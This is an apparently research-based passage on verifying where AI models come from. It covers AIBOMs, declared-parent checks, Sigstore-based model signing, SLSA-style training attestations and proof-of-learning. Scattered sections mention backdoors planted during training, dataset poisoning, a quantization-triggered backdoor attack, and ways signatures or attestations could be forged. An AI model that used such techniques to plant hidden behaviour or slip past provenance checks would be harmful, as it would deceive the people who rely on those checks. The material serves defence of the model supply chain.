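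According to the team, reuse without the licence text and copyright notice may fall outside the licence and expose users to copyright claims. Complete documentation was often lost in reuse. Among models trained on datasets with both the text and a notice, 27.59% kept the dataset's notice, and only 5.75% of applications built on models with both kept the model's notice. *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, an earlier study by the same group (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025), found that 35.5% of the steps from a model to an application replaced restrictive terms with a permissive licence.

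SPDX defines the declared licence as the one in the model's files. If an AIBOM generator copied the hub's label into that field, then for most permissively labelled models it would record a licence whose text isn't in the files.

### Checking declared parents and datasets

Few studies have tested whether a model's declared parent is its real one. Such tests can't rely on the hub's base_model field because, as Bin Adil and Aamir point out, nobody verifies it. They tested their own lineage tool on 15 models whose developers had confirmed the parentage in their own documents.

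Ritch (2026), in *Spanner*, checked the declared parents of 101 models against the models' weights. A fine-tune's weights normally stay close to its parent's, while the weights of independently trained models have almost nothing in common. Two of the 101 models looked unrelated to the parents they listed. Another eleven, eight of them from one project, had weights close to those of the listed parent but much closer to those of another model. Those eight listed Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B, but their weights were nearly identical to those of Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the version before Alibaba trained it to follow instructions.

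Ritch calls these entries unverified, not wrong. One of the two apparent mismatches is Llama-3.2-0.5B-Instruct, whose listed parent is twice its size. Somebody may have cut the parent down and retrained it so heavily that the resemblance disappeared. In Ritch's tests, Meta's Llama-3.2-1B also looked unrelated to Llama-3.1-8B, although Meta made it by shrinking the larger model and then training the result on other models' outputs.

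A mismatch rate of about 2% offers limited reassurance, because Ritch checked only 101 labels on a hub with about three million models and did not choose them at random. The labels also come only from publishers who named a parent model, and the rate could be much higher among people with a reason to conceal one.

Other checks compare one record with another. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) compared the parent model's name in the model card with the name in the configuration file, and found no disagreements where both gave one. This shows that the records are consistent, but both could repeat the same mistake, especially if the same software filled them in.

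Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues tried to find every dataset listed for the models in their sample and for those models' ancestors. They matched 10,193 of 12,514 names to datasets on Hugging Face. The other 19% could be misspelled names or datasets that are private, deleted or hosted elsewhere. A match confirms that the dataset exists but doesn't show that the developer trained the model on it.

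Users seldom look beyond the published record. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026) surveyed people who publish models on Hugging Face and people who use them in GitHub projects. It found that 60% of the publishers and 40% of the users verified a base model from the hub's tags and model cards. Publications and the developer's reputation were the next most common methods. All three methods depend largely on what developers and publishers choose to disclose.

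### Repeated errors and countable gaps

The main criticism of AIBOMs generated from model cards is that they repeat the cards' errors. *AIBoMGen* (2026), which proposes creating the AIBOM during training instead, argues that anyone can edit the declarations used to generate such a file and that no cryptographic check ties them to the model, so the documentation may not match the model's real properties. D'Avino and colleagues acknowledge that their own tool's output is only as reliable as the cards it reads. Converting a doubtful claim to a standard format might also make it look more official.

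OWASP presents its generator more modestly, as a way to organize the available information and help users see what is missing. This is a reasonable defence, because a company with AIBOMs for 97,940 models could exclude every model that lists no dataset, which nobody could do by comparing that many prose model cards by hand.

However, counting gaps works only if the tool finds the information that is there, and more than a fifth of the apparent gaps in ALOHA's AIBOMs were fields whose information was in an unexpected place. A completeness score also gives publishers a reason to fill in fields, whether or not the entries are true. If anon-tuner named another model instead of the laboratory's as the parent of helper-7b, the score would stay the same. The false entry could send the company to the wrong laboratory, whereas an empty field would at least show that it had to look elsewhere for the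 parent.

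## Signing a model: how it works and what a valid signature shows

A digital signature can firmly link a model card or an AIBOM to particular weight files, a link these documents may otherwise lack. Under OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), a specification from the Open Source Security Foundation, one signature covers all of a model's files. A user can check that the weights, configuration and tokenizer are the ones a particular signer released.

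### From files to a signature

The signer runs a program on the model's folder. The program hashes all the files except those storing version history, and writes a manifest of their paths and hashes. It can use either SHA-256 or BLAKE2 as the hash function, according to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025).

The program then turns the manifest into an in-toto statement. In-toto is a general format for claims about software. Each statement has a subject (what the claim is about) and a predicate (the claim itself). Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the documentation for the standard OMS program, describes the subject as the list of paths and hashes. The predicate's type marks the statement as a model signature. The predicate could also hold the contents of a model card, but the project has left that for later.

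Next, the program signs the statement with a private key and puts both the statement and the signature in a Dead Simple Signing Envelope (DSSE). It adds whatever is needed to check the signature, such as a public key or a certificate, and saves everything as a Sigstore bundle, by default a small file called model.sig. Because the bundle is separate from the model, the signer doesn't have to alter or repackage the weights.

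To check a model, the user's program verifies the signature on the statement, hashes the files on the user's disk and compares the hashes with the signed manifest. In Red Hat's demonstration, a developer signs IBM's Granite 3.2 2B, deletes its configuration file and runs the check again, and it fails.

Developers of ordinary software have often signed each file separately. Red Hat points out that users can then mix signed files that don't belong together, such as the configuration from an old release and the weights from a new one, and each file would still pass its own check. OMS prevents this because one signature covers the whole list of files.

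The list normally includes the README file, so a laboratory that corrects a typo in its model card has to sign the model again. IBM's *Signature verification* instructions tell users to make sure that nobody has added, removed or modified any file in their copy of a signed model.

### One changed byte

Suppose a model consists of three tiny files, each containing one word. The signer hashes them with SHA-256 and signs the manifest. Someone then capitalizes the "h" in the weight file, which changes one byte.

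| File | Original contents | Hash in the signed manifest | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| weights | hello | 2cf24dba… | 185f8db3… |
| configuration | abc | ba7816bf… | ba7816bf… |
| tokenizer | test | 9f86d081… | 9f86d081… |

If an attacker changes a weight file but not the manifest, the manifest's signature is still valid, but the file no longer matches its entry and the check fails. If the attacker also changes the entry to the new file's hash, 185f8db3, the files match the manifest but the signature is no longer valid.

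To pass both tests, the attacker has to sign a new manifest. An attacker who lacks the original private key must use a different one, which produces a valid signature from a different signer. The user will notice only if the program checks that the signer is the one the user expected.

### Keys, certificates and Sigstore

OMS lets the signer choose the type of key. With the simplest, a bare key pair, users have to get the public key from a source they trust. A certificate adds a name to the public key. An organization called a certificate authority signs the certificate to confirm that the key belongs to that name. Signers can also sign their own certificates, but then only the signer vouches for the name.

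NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* tells users to download the model, its signature and the company's public certificate, all of which come from NVIDIA's own servers. An attacker who controlled those servers could replace all three, and only users who already had the genuine certificate could tell.

Signers have to keep a long-lived private key secret for years and replace it if somebody steals it. Google, which helped to develop the model-signing program, argues that the average developer doesn't want to do this and recommends Sigstore instead. Sigstore is a public service that replaces the long-lived key with a login:

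1. The signing program opens a login page run by Google, GitHub or Microsoft. After the login, that company issues a token that identifies the account.
2. The program creates a new key pair and sends the public key and the token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority.
3. Fulcio issues a certificate that links the key to the account. It is valid just long enough to sign one model, according to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*.
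4. The program signs the model's statement and sends a record of the signature, with the certificate, to Rekor, Sigstore's public log.
5. Rekor adds an entry and returns a proof, which the program saves in the bundle. The program no longer needs the private key.

The log entry includes the time, so a user can confirm years later that the signer used the certificate while it was valid. Automated services such as GitHub Actions can also log in, and their certificates name a particular workflow in a particular project instead of a person.

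To check a Sigstore signature, the user has to enter the expected account and login provider. For its Granite models, IBM gives the address Granite.Preview@ibm.com and the company's own login service. The program can't supply these as defaults, because the user decides whom to trust. An email address at a company's domain is easier to recognize than a string of random digits, but the user still has to learn from IBM that the address is the right one.

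### The transparency log

Rekor is a transparency log, a public list in which nobody can change or remove entries unnoticed. For this it relies on a Merkle tree, built by hashing every entry and then repeatedly hashing the results in pairs until a single value, the root, remains. Changing any old entry would change the root. With eight entries, someone who has one of them needs only three other hashes to recompute the root, and with a billion entries about thirty. The proof in the bundle contains these hashes. Rekor also signs the root, which is then called a checkpoint.

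The log can't stop a thief or a dishonest employee from signing a model in a laboratory's name. But a signature needs a log entry to pass the check, so the laboratory can find the signature there. Sigstore advises signers to watch the log for their own identity and is developing a program to do this automatically. In August 2025 it released a copy of the log that researchers can search.

An insider could sign two versions of a model and send one to a single customer, and both would pass the signature check. The public log would contain both signatures, but somebody would have to notice the extra one. Google's claim that the log ensures every user gets exactly the same model is therefore too strong.

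### The cost of hashing large models

To hash a model, a program has to read every byte. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) reports that GPT2-XL, a model with 1.6 billion weights, took up to 26 seconds to hash on an ordinary processor, depending on the hash function. The model was 8.6 gigabytes in those tests. At the slowest rate, the laboratory's 15.2-gigabyte model in the running example would take about 46 seconds, and the 131-gigabyte version of Meta's Llama 3.1 on NVIDIA's hub would take between six and seven minutes.

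This delay matters little for a company that checks a model once, after downloading it. But Gan and Ghodsi argue that users should ideally check a model every time they load it, because someone inside an organization can tamper with the stored files. They cite an intern who sabotaged models at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The delays add up for a company that starts many copies of a model each day.

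Standard hash functions process a file in order because each step needs the result of the one before. The model-signing program can instead divide a file into pieces, called shards, and list a hash for each, so several processor cores can hash them at the same time. Gan and Ghodsi's system, Sentry, hashes the weights on the graphics processor (GPU) that runs the model. It divides them into blocks of 8,192 bytes, hashes many blocks at once and combines the results in a Merkle tree.

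Using the hash function SHA-3, Sentry hashed GPT2-XL on a GPU up to 269 times as fast as the ordinary processor did, which would reduce 26 seconds to about a tenth of a second. The GPU's advantage is smaller with SHA-256, because modern processors have special instructions for it. With that function, Sentry was 1.1 to 30 times as fast on the same GPU, depending on the model and method, and up to 52 times as fast on a data-centre GPU. Its fastest method needed 54 megabytes of extra memory for GPT2-XL, while a simpler method that first copied the weights into one continuous block needed 8.6 gigabytes. Producing the signature itself took about 9 milliseconds.

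Sentry can also record a separate hash for each layer. If someone fine-tuned a model but left some layers unchanged, a user could confirm that those layers came from the original. But Sentry hashes the weights in the GPU's memory, not the files on disk, so its model hashes don't cover the chat template, and a user can't compare them with the file hashes in an ordinary OMS manifest. Sentry works only on NVIDIA GPUs.

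### What the user learns from a successful check

A successful check shows that someone with access to a particular key or account signed a list of exactly these files. It doesn't show that the signer made the model, since anyone can download a model and sign it. NVIDIA's hub displays a "Signed" badge for its copy of Llama 3.1, but users verify the model with NVIDIA's certificate, not Meta's. They have to trust that NVIDIA obtained the right files from Meta.

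A valid signature is also no evidence that a model is safe. If an attacker plants a backdoor during training, the laboratory will sign a model that contains it. Google acknowledges that the guarantee depends on a trustworthy training system. The signature on a faulty release also stays valid after the laboratory replaces that release, so an attacker could offer the old release as the current one and it would still pass verification.

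A laboratory can place its AIBOM in the model's folder before signing. The signature then ties the AIBOM to the weights, so nobody else can edit the AIBOM unnoticed. The signature is also evidence that the laboratory made the claims in the AIBOM, which could matter if one of them turns out to be false. But a laboratory can sign a false list of datasets, so users need evidence about the training run itself.

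### The signature after quantization

Suppose the laboratory in the running example signed lab-7b, and the signed manifest lists the weight files, the configuration and the tokenizer files. The anonymous account anon-tuner then fine-tuned the model, which changed the weights. Any tokenizer files that anon-tuner copied unchanged still match the manifest, but the weight files don't, so the fine-tuned model fails the check against the laboratory's signature.

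The second account's four-bit copy is a single file, and the laboratory's manifest lists neither the file nor its hash. If the second account copied the laboratory's model.sig to its own page, the company's check would fail.

The check would also fail if the second account had quantized lab-7b directly and honestly, so the company can't tell an honest conversion from tampering by the failure alone. The laboratory could avoid this problem for its own model by making and signing a quantized copy too, but it can't do this for derivatives it has never seen.

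The two anonymous accounts could sign their own versions. The company could then find valid signatures by three different signers, but the signatures wouldn't show that the models were related. A basic OMS manifest lists a model's files and has no entry for its parent.

### Who signs models

NVIDIA began signing every model it publishes in its NGC Catalog in March 2025. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first stable version of the model-signing program on April 4. In June 2025 OpenSSF made the signature format a specification, OMS, which *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues) described as ready for use. However, the program's package page still listed the program as "alpha" in October 2025.

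Google's hub, Kaggle, instead tried a prototype that signs each model automatically when a user uploads it, as OpenSSF's *Case Study* (July 2025) describes. The hub confirms the user's identity, gets a certificate from Sigstore, signs the model and displays the result. Publishers don't have to do anything new, but users have to trust the hub, because someone who controlled its systems could sign a model in any user's name. OpenSSF calls the work an experiment and doesn't report how many models Kaggle has signed.

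Publishers on Hugging Face decide whether to sign their models. IBM signs all the versions of Granite 4.0 that it publishes there. IBM called these models the first in the world to be both certified under the AI management standard ISO 42001 and cryptographically signed, according to *IBM Releases Open-Source Granite 4.0 Generative AI* (Crouse, 2025). NVIDIA had been signing models for about six months by then, so Granite 4.0 could be the first only to combine signing with certification. IBM's instructions describe model signing as experimental.

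Hugging Face also lets users sign commits, the individual changes to a repository. Each signature covers only one commit, so a model may have both signed and unsigned parts. The best-known count comes from *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues, 2024), which found about 1,240 signed commits among the 2.02 million made on Hugging Face in 2023. The hub's own check accepted only 296 of the signed commits. Nobody appears to have published a newer count for the hub, or any count of the OMS signatures on it.

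For software in general, *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) found signatures on 17.59% of 5.87 billion commits. Only 0.02% of the signed commits used Sigstore or similar certificates, and nearly all the others used PGP, an older system in which people manage their own keys. Many signatures may involve no decision by the developer, since GitHub automatically signs commits made on its website. *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub* (2025) found valid signatures on 33% of 869,437 commits, but the share fell to 9.65% without these commits and those by bots.

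Schorlemmer and colleagues found a similar pattern across four platforms. Maven Central, which distributes Java software, requires signatures, and 97.1% of its files had them in 2023. The other three had signatures on 1% of files or less. Well-known attacks, including the 2020 attack on the software company SolarWinds, had no discernible effect on signing. Requiring or automating signing seems to increase it far more than news of attacks does.

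Signatures protect people only if somebody checks them. Maruseac and colleagues recommend checking a model when it reaches a hub, when a company chooses it for an application and when a developer uses it to train another model. Sigstore has introduced an add-on that checks models on Kubernetes, a common system for running applications on servers.

### How signatures age

Software can stay in use for 20 years, but its signatures may become untrustworthy within ten, according to Trail of Bits' *Building cryptographic agility into Sigstore* (2026). One reason is that keys expire. Of the signatures that Schorlemmer and colleagues found on Maven Central in 2023, 15% had an expired key. Sigstore largely avoids this problem because its log records when each signer used a certificate.

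A more serious danger is that someone finds a practical way to calculate private keys from public ones. The usual concern is a future quantum computer. Transparency.dev's *trustfabric and post quantum* explains that attackers could then forge signatures, which would become effectively meaningless. A user with an old model and a valid signature couldn't tell whether the signature came from the original signer or a forger.

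On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They didn't name the algorithms, so outsiders can't tell whether the weaknesses affect model signatures. The companies said the public faced no immediate threat and the findings didn't affect the post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards agency, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than previously planned.

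Model signers depend largely on Sigstore for a similar change, because OMS uses Sigstore's bundle format. Sigstore originally built one signature scheme, ECDSA with the P-256 curve, into most of its software. Let's Encrypt, a provider of website certificates, notes that NIST's draft guidance would discourage P-256 after 2030 and disallow it after 2035. NIST proposed these dates before the December announcement.

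Trail of Bits, a security company, spent two years making it possible to replace Sigstore's signature scheme. Sigstore has a fixed list of approved combinations, and the people who run or use the service choose from it in their settings. Giving users a free choice would have been risky, because in some earlier systems a file could specify how to check its own signature, and attackers specified "none". Trail of Bits also implemented two post-quantum schemes, including ML-DSA, one of NIST's standards.

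Sigstore (2025) planned to let signers experiment with ML-DSA keys first. It would add ML-DSA to its public service only after Go, the programming language it uses, included a well-tested implementation. According to Let's Encrypt, Go 1.27 adds ML-DSA to its standard library.

Current signatures take up about 72 bytes, while ML-DSA signatures take up 3,309 bytes in the ML-DSA-65 version and 4,627 in ML-DSA-87. *Quantum Proofing Sigstore* (Conner, 2026) compared three designs for the service.

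| Design | Part with post-quantum protection | Size of a bundle |
|---|---|---|
| Current system | None | 6.5 KB |
| Extra signatures on the log | Log | 16.9 KB |
| An extra signature in every certificate | Certificate | 43.6 KB |
| One extra signature for a batch of certificates | Certificate | 15.1 KB |

Sigstore could combine either certificate design with the extra signatures on the log. Even the largest bundle is tiny next to a 15-gigabyte model, but Sigstore has to store log entries for all the software that people sign with it. Batching keeps the entries small, but signers have to wait for a batch to fill and every user needs new software. None of the designs changes the signature on the model itself, which depends on the signer's own key.

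Protecting the log first would still help. In *Dual-sign checkpoint with PQC signing algorithm*, Hayden-IO proposes signing each checkpoint with both a current scheme and ML-DSA. An attacker who worked out a signer's private key would still need a log entry for a forged signature, and the signer could find that entry. The attacker also couldn't add a backdated entry. Signatures made with a bare key or an ordinary certificate have no log entry, so users would have no such evidence of when the signer made them.

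Sigstore had not settled on a design by May 2026, when Conner listed the choice of design and the timeline as open questions. Sigstore reported in 2026 that its community had proposed a timeline and plan. *Simplicity through Transparency*, a talk by Sigstore maintainer Blauzvern, presents a more thorough redesign that would reduce the proof accompanying a signature to little more than a signed checkpoint.

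Laboratories can sign their old models again with a new scheme if they still have the original files or reliable hashes of them. If anon-tuner had signed helper-7b and then abandoned the account, nobody else could renew that signature.

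## Signed statements about how a model was made

A valid signature on helper-7b would link its files to the account anon-tuner, but the company would have only anon-tuner's word that the model came from lab-7b. A provenance attestation is a signed statement about how somebody made a model, ideally from a witness who observed the work. It has four parts: a subject (the files, identified by their hashes), a claim about the process, the witness, and the witness's signature. For helper-7b, a computing service might attest that it ran a specific training program on lab-7b and helper-chats and produced files with those hashes.

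With a bare signature, the signer and the user have to agree separately on what it means, such as that the signer published the file or that the file passed a test. An attestation contains the claim, so a signer can use one key for many kinds of statement. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, distinguishes claims about a model's hash, about how it was made, and about other properties such as a test score. An ordinary OMS signature covers only the hash. The Coalition expected later versions of the model-signing program to support provenance attestations.

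An unsigned AIBOM can contain the same claim and hash as an attestation, but nobody has vouched for it and anyone could have edited it. If anon-tuner signs its own AIBOM, the result is technically an attestation, but only anon-tuner has vouched for it.

### Provenance for ordinary software

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an OpenSSF specification for protecting and recording builds, the processes that turn source code into finished programs. A developer submits code and settings to a build platform such as GitHub Actions. The platform runs the build steps in one environment, and a separate part of the platform, the control plane, writes the provenance. Version 1.2 has four build levels.

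| Level | Requirement | Difficulty of forging the provenance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | There is no provenance to forge |
| 1 | Provenance exists, but may be unsigned | Trivial |
| 2 | A hosted platform generates and signs it | Takes a deliberate attack, which may be easy |
| 3 | The platform also isolates builds and protects its signing key from the build steps | Beyond most attackers |

An attacker used leaked credentials to upload a malicious file to the site where Codecov's customers downloaded its software. Provenance would have shown that the file had not come from the expected build. Users benefit from provenance only if they know what to expect, so they have to check the inputs and the platform as well as the signature. They should also accept each signer only for certain platforms. For example, they should accept Google's signature for Google Cloud Build, but not GitHub's.

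Even Level 3 has gaps. The platform only has to make its best effort to list everything a build downloads. A level also applies to a single build, so a Level 3 program may contain components with no provenance. SLSA does not protect users from a producer who deliberately makes malicious software.

### Training as a build

Google (2023) argued that SLSA needs no special extension for models, because training is a kind of build and a dataset is a kind of dependency. It did want better ways to describe datasets and pretrained models. Suppose anon-tuner fine-tuned helper-7b on a computing service called TrainCo. The main fields of the provenance might look like this, with one hash for each model, computed from the hashes of its files:

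| SLSA field | Content |
|---|---|
| subject | helper-7b, hash e41f… |
| buildType | TrainCo's fine-tuning job |
| externalParameters | The settings anon-tuner chose, such as the learning rate |
| resolvedDependencies | lab-7b, hash 7a90…; helper-chats, hash c3d2… |
| builder.id | TrainCo |

Unlike the parent named in an AIBOM, the parent's hash here comes from the service that loaded the file.

Training large models fits this scheme less well. Google recommended existing build platforms only for models that can train without GPUs or similar processors, which excludes almost all language models. A large training run can also last for weeks and restart several times from saved checkpoints of the weights. Level 3 requires a fresh environment for each build, so a platform would have to treat the whole run as one build, or attest each stretch separately and list the checkpoint it started from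 as an input. If an engineer logged in halfway through to lower the learning rate, the platform would have to record that change too. People also choose and write training data by hand before the run starts, and SLSA treats this data as a source without tracing it further back.

Many developers can't publish their training data, for legal or commercial reasons. An attestation can still contain the data's hash, which an auditor with access to the data can check. Sharif (2026), in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, proposes hashing every document into a Merkle tree. The developer could then prove that one document was in the collection without revealing the others. For the 15 million documents in Sharif's example, the proof would need about 24 hashes. The tree is much less useful for proving to a copyright holder that a document was absent, because the developer may have trained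 on documents that it never put in the tree.

Sharif's proposal is an individual Internet-Draft, which anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that sets internet standards. It is not an IETF standard, and it expired on October 2, 2026.

Very large datasets are also slow to hash, so Safronov and colleagues suggest signing the hashes of a sample of the data. If a sample covers 1% of the blocks and somebody later changes 250 blocks at random, the chance that the sample misses every change is 0.99 to the power of 250, or about 8%. But an attacker who knows which blocks are in the sample can avoid detection by changing only other blocks.

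An honest platform can also produce a true but misleading attestation. Anon-tuner could write a training script that ignores lab-7b, downloads finished weights from elsewhere and saves them as its output. TrainCo would correctly attest that it loaded lab-7b, ran the script and got these files. The company would have to read the script to discover the trick. Anon-tuner couldn't do this if TrainCo ran only its own training programs.

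### AIBoMGen, a platform that writes the AIBOM itself

AIBoMGen, a prototype from Ghent University and the research centre imec, takes this stricter approach. Developers submit files and settings, but they can't run their own code. A job goes through five steps:

1. The developer uploads a model, a dataset and training settings through a web interface.
2. A scheduler sends the job to a worker, which runs a fixed training program in an isolated container.
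3. The worker trains the model and records the software environment, the use of computing resources and the results.
4. It hashes the inputs and outputs and signs a record of them in the in-toto format.
5. It writes an AIBOM in CycloneDX format that refers to this record, signs the AIBOM and uploads everything to storage where only the platform can write.

The developer doesn't write any of the AIBOM and can't skip it. A recipient of the model can have the platform check the AIBOM and the in-toto record together, the in-toto record alone, one file against that record, or every file in storage. These checks run on the platform's servers, so a cautious user would verify the signatures independently with the platform's public key.

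*AIBoMGen* reports that its system reliably detected unauthorized changes to all the recorded files. Its threat analysis notes that an attacker might hide code in an uploaded model file, so the worker loads models in a restricted mode. Containers are read-only and have few privileges, although an attacker who escaped from one could still corrupt the training. The platform signs every job with the same key, so anyone who stole it could forge any record. The platform checks that a dataset has the right structure, but not whether someone has poisoned it.

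The researchers measured how much time creating an AIBOM added to training on a machine with a consumer graphics card. Training took 13.1 seconds for five passes through the data and 230.8 seconds for 100 passes. Creating the AIBOM took between 0.35 and 0.39 seconds on average in every case, which is about 3% of the shortest training time and less than 0.2% of the longest.

However, more passes don't increase the amount of data the platform hashes, so this test can't show how much time hashing would add for a larger model. At the slowest speed Gan and Ghodsi measured, hashing both lab-7b and helper-7b would take about a minute and a half, which is still short compared with a fine-tuning run of several hours.

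The restriction on developers' code is a bigger drawback than the hashing. AIBoMGen supports only classification and regression in TensorFlow, on images and tables, so anon-tuner couldn't have used it to fine-tune a language model. The platform's designers would have to add and vet each new training method. They suggest that secure hardware could eventually let developers run more of their own code.

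### Records that cover several steps

AIBoMGen covers only training and leaves automatically linking the AIBOMs of successive models to future work. TAIBOM, the framework by Safronov and colleagues, has separate signed entries for datasets, training code, weights, settings and the program that runs the finished model. Each entry contains hashes and links to the entries it depends on. If somebody finds a flaw in a training library, a program can follow the links to every model trained with that library.

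Safronov and colleagues compare TAIBOM with other formats by argument rather than experiment, and they understate what SPDX can do. They write that SPDX can't distinguish training data from test data, but SPDX 3 has "trainedOn" and "testedOn" relationships. TAIBOM's more important addition is a signature on each entry, which lets a user check who vouched for a dataset and whether it has changed since. The team notes that "trusted" in TAIBOM does not mean "secure", and they have no method yet for withdrawing trust from a dataset later found to contain planted text.

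*Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (Radanliev, Santos and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that records what happens while a job runs in a trusted research environment, a secure facility where researchers analyse sensitive data such as health records. Small programs inside the job's container list the installed software, track which libraries and models the job loads, and hash the results. The team tested the system under controlled and partly simulated conditions, including on a model that predicts cancer outcomes. The team used the AIBOMs to rebuild the software environments at four sites with 98.7% fidelity, and the time an analyst spent on each check fell from 110 to 41 minutes.

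The 98.7% figure is about rebuilding software, and the team did not report testing whether a dishonest researcher could falsify the record. This might be possible because the recording programs run in the same container as the researcher's code. SLSA Level 3 requires the platform to generate or verify every field of the provenance outside the user's build steps.

Sharif's draft covers the longest chain, with signed records for the training data, the weights, quantization, deployment and each answer the model gives. Every record contains the hash of the one before it. The quantization record lists the hashes of the original weights, the quantized copy and the conversion program, plus the largest rounding error in each layer. With a scale of 0.02, rounding normally changes a weight by no more than 0.01, so an error of 0.05 would be suspicious.

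This check could expose a quantizer who edited the weights crudely. It would not stop an attack in which somebody trains the original model so that harmful behaviour appears only after ordinary quantization, because the quantizer would convert the model faithfully and the rounding errors would be normal. The draft lists this kind of attack among its threats and cites a success rate of 88.7% from earlier research.

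### Linking the three records by hash

A signature, an AIBOM and an attestation can all contain the hash of the same weights. The Coalition for Secure AI suggests computing a single root hash from a model's list of files that other documents can use to refer to the model. A user hashes the downloaded files and checks the result against all three records.

Matching hashes link each record to the weights but not to the other records. If somebody replaces helper-7b's AIBOM with one that has the correct hash of the weights but a false list of datasets, the new AIBOM still matches the model. The signature or the attestation must therefore also cover the AIBOM's own hash.

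The records can't all use one hash of the whole folder. If the AIBOM is in the folder, adding the folder's hash to the AIBOM changes the AIBOM, which changes the folder's hash. The publisher can avoid this by listing only the weight files' hashes in the AIBOM. The signature can then cover both the weights and the finished AIBOM, and the attestation can list both as outputs of the training job.

With the records linked in this way, a user would see the following after a swap:

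| Swapped item | Result of the check |
|---|---|
| Weights | The new hash matches none of the records |
| AIBOM | Its hash doesn't match the one in the signature or the attestation |
| Attestation, replaced with one from another run | Its subject has the wrong hash |
| Attestation, replaced with a false one about the same weights | The hashes match and the signature is valid, but it comes from a different witness |
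| Signature, replaced with another person's | The files match, but the signer is different |

The last two swaps succeed unless the user also checks whose keys signed the records.

The Coalition recommends signing a model as soon as training ends, because an insider could alter it before publication. It also considers a second attestation at publication useful. If the two contain different hashes, somebody changed the files in between, perhaps for a legitimate reason such as converting them to another format.

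### The choice of witness

An attestation moves the user's trust from the developer to the witness. An earlier version of the SLSA specification acknowledged that "there is no option but to trust the builder." The builder here includes the platform's software and hardware and the people who run it. If a laboratory trains a model in its own data centre, it is both developer and witness, and can sign whatever it likes. In Sharif's scheme, anyone who controls the provider's root key can forge the entire chain.

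A laboratory can use an internal witness to stop a single employee from swapping a dataset or releasing weights from an unapproved run, and SLSA lists such internal use among its main applications. But an internal witness gives people outside the laboratory little protection from the laboratory itself.

The usual response is to divide the work among organizations and publish the statements. One organization chooses the data, another runs the training and signs the attestation, and a third keeps a transparency log. The Coalition argues that attackers then have to compromise several parties to hide what they did. If a signer names one dataset for a model in March and another in September, the log keeps both statements, but a reader can't tell which is true.

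This works better for small developers, who often rent computing power already. A large laboratory would have to trust an outside operator with its data and unreleased weights. *AIBoMGen* suggests that a government consumer protection agency could back a training platform. That would make the witness more independent, but the laboratory would still have to hand over its data and weights. An auditor could instead inspect the laboratory's own platform from time to time, but wouldn't check every run. Outsiders could also repeat part of the training, or a chip could serve as the witness.

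In the running example, suppose the laboratory attested its training run, TrainCo attested the fine-tune, and another service attested the quantization. All three statements are in a public log. The company hashes the file in its app and finds the quantization record, which contains helper-7b's hash. It uses that hash to find TrainCo's record, which identifies lab-7b and helper-chats, and from there it finds the laboratory's statement.

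The company now has good evidence of the file's lineage without knowing who is behind either account. SLSA deliberately allows pseudonyms, and the company relies on the two services, which are named businesses that could lose customers. If helper-7b is still online, the company can test all three models with the same questions. If the fault appears in helper-7b but not in lab-7b, it probably came from the fine-tune.

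Finding the cause within the fine-tune is harder. TrainCo recorded the hash of helper-chats, but it may not have kept the data, and anon-tuner may have deleted it. The Coalition's remedy for a false claim is to trust its author less in future, which has little effect on an account holder who can open a new account. If the fault is already in lab-7b, the company has only the laboratory's own statement about the data it used, and a dataset the laboratory left out would not appear in the log.

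The chain also depends on where anon-tuner trained helper-7b. If it had used its own graphics cards, the quantization record would still lead the company to helper-7b's hash, but the company would again have only anon-tuner's word for how helper-7b was made.

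## Checking a training record by re-running part of the training

TrainCo's attestation about helper-7b is only as reliable as TrainCo. With ordinary software, a user who doubts the builder can build the program again from its source code. If the developers have removed details that vary between builds, such as timestamps, anyone who uses the same code and tools gets a file with the same hash. A matching hash confirms that the program was built from that code, so the user doesn't have to trust the builder.

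The equivalent for lab-7b would be to retrain the model from the recorded data and settings. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) points out that repeating every training run would take as much computing as the originals. The auditor would also need the laboratory's private data and training records. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) says that commercial concerns may make developers hesitant to reveal such records.

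### Why a second training run gives different weights

Even an auditor with enough money and all the data would usually end up with different weights, because computers round numbers. Near 100 million, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are 8 apart, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of addition:

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

In the second line, the computer rounds 100,000,001 back to 100,000,000, and the 1 disappears.

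A GPU divides a long sum among thousands of threads, and different types of GPU divide it differently. The results differ in their last digits, and the differences grow because each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced. Most machine-learning software has a "deterministic" mode, but Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, explain that this mode guarantees the same result only on the same machine.

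Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, measured the effect on a small image classifier by repeating its training with the same starting weights and the same data in the same order. The new final weights were 97% as far from the originals as those of an independently trained model. Deterministic mode reduced this to 58% but didn't help with a larger classifier. When they repeated only one step from a saved copy of the weights, the difference was about 0.1%.

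### Proof-of-learning

Jia and colleagues therefore proposed checking short stretches of training, each from its own saved starting point. Their scheme, proof-of-learning, works as follows:

1. During training, the trainer regularly saves a checkpoint of the weights. The trainer also records the settings, which data went into each step, and hashes of that data.
2. The trainer encrypts this record for the verifier, signs it and publishes it, ideally with a timestamp.
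3. The verifier checks the starting weights. They should either look like random numbers of the declared kind or come from a model with its own proof.
4. The verifier chooses some segments, the stretches between two checkpoints. For each, it loads the first checkpoint, repeats the recorded steps and compares the result with the second checkpoint.
5. The verifier accepts the segment if the distance between the two sets of weights is below a chosen tolerance.

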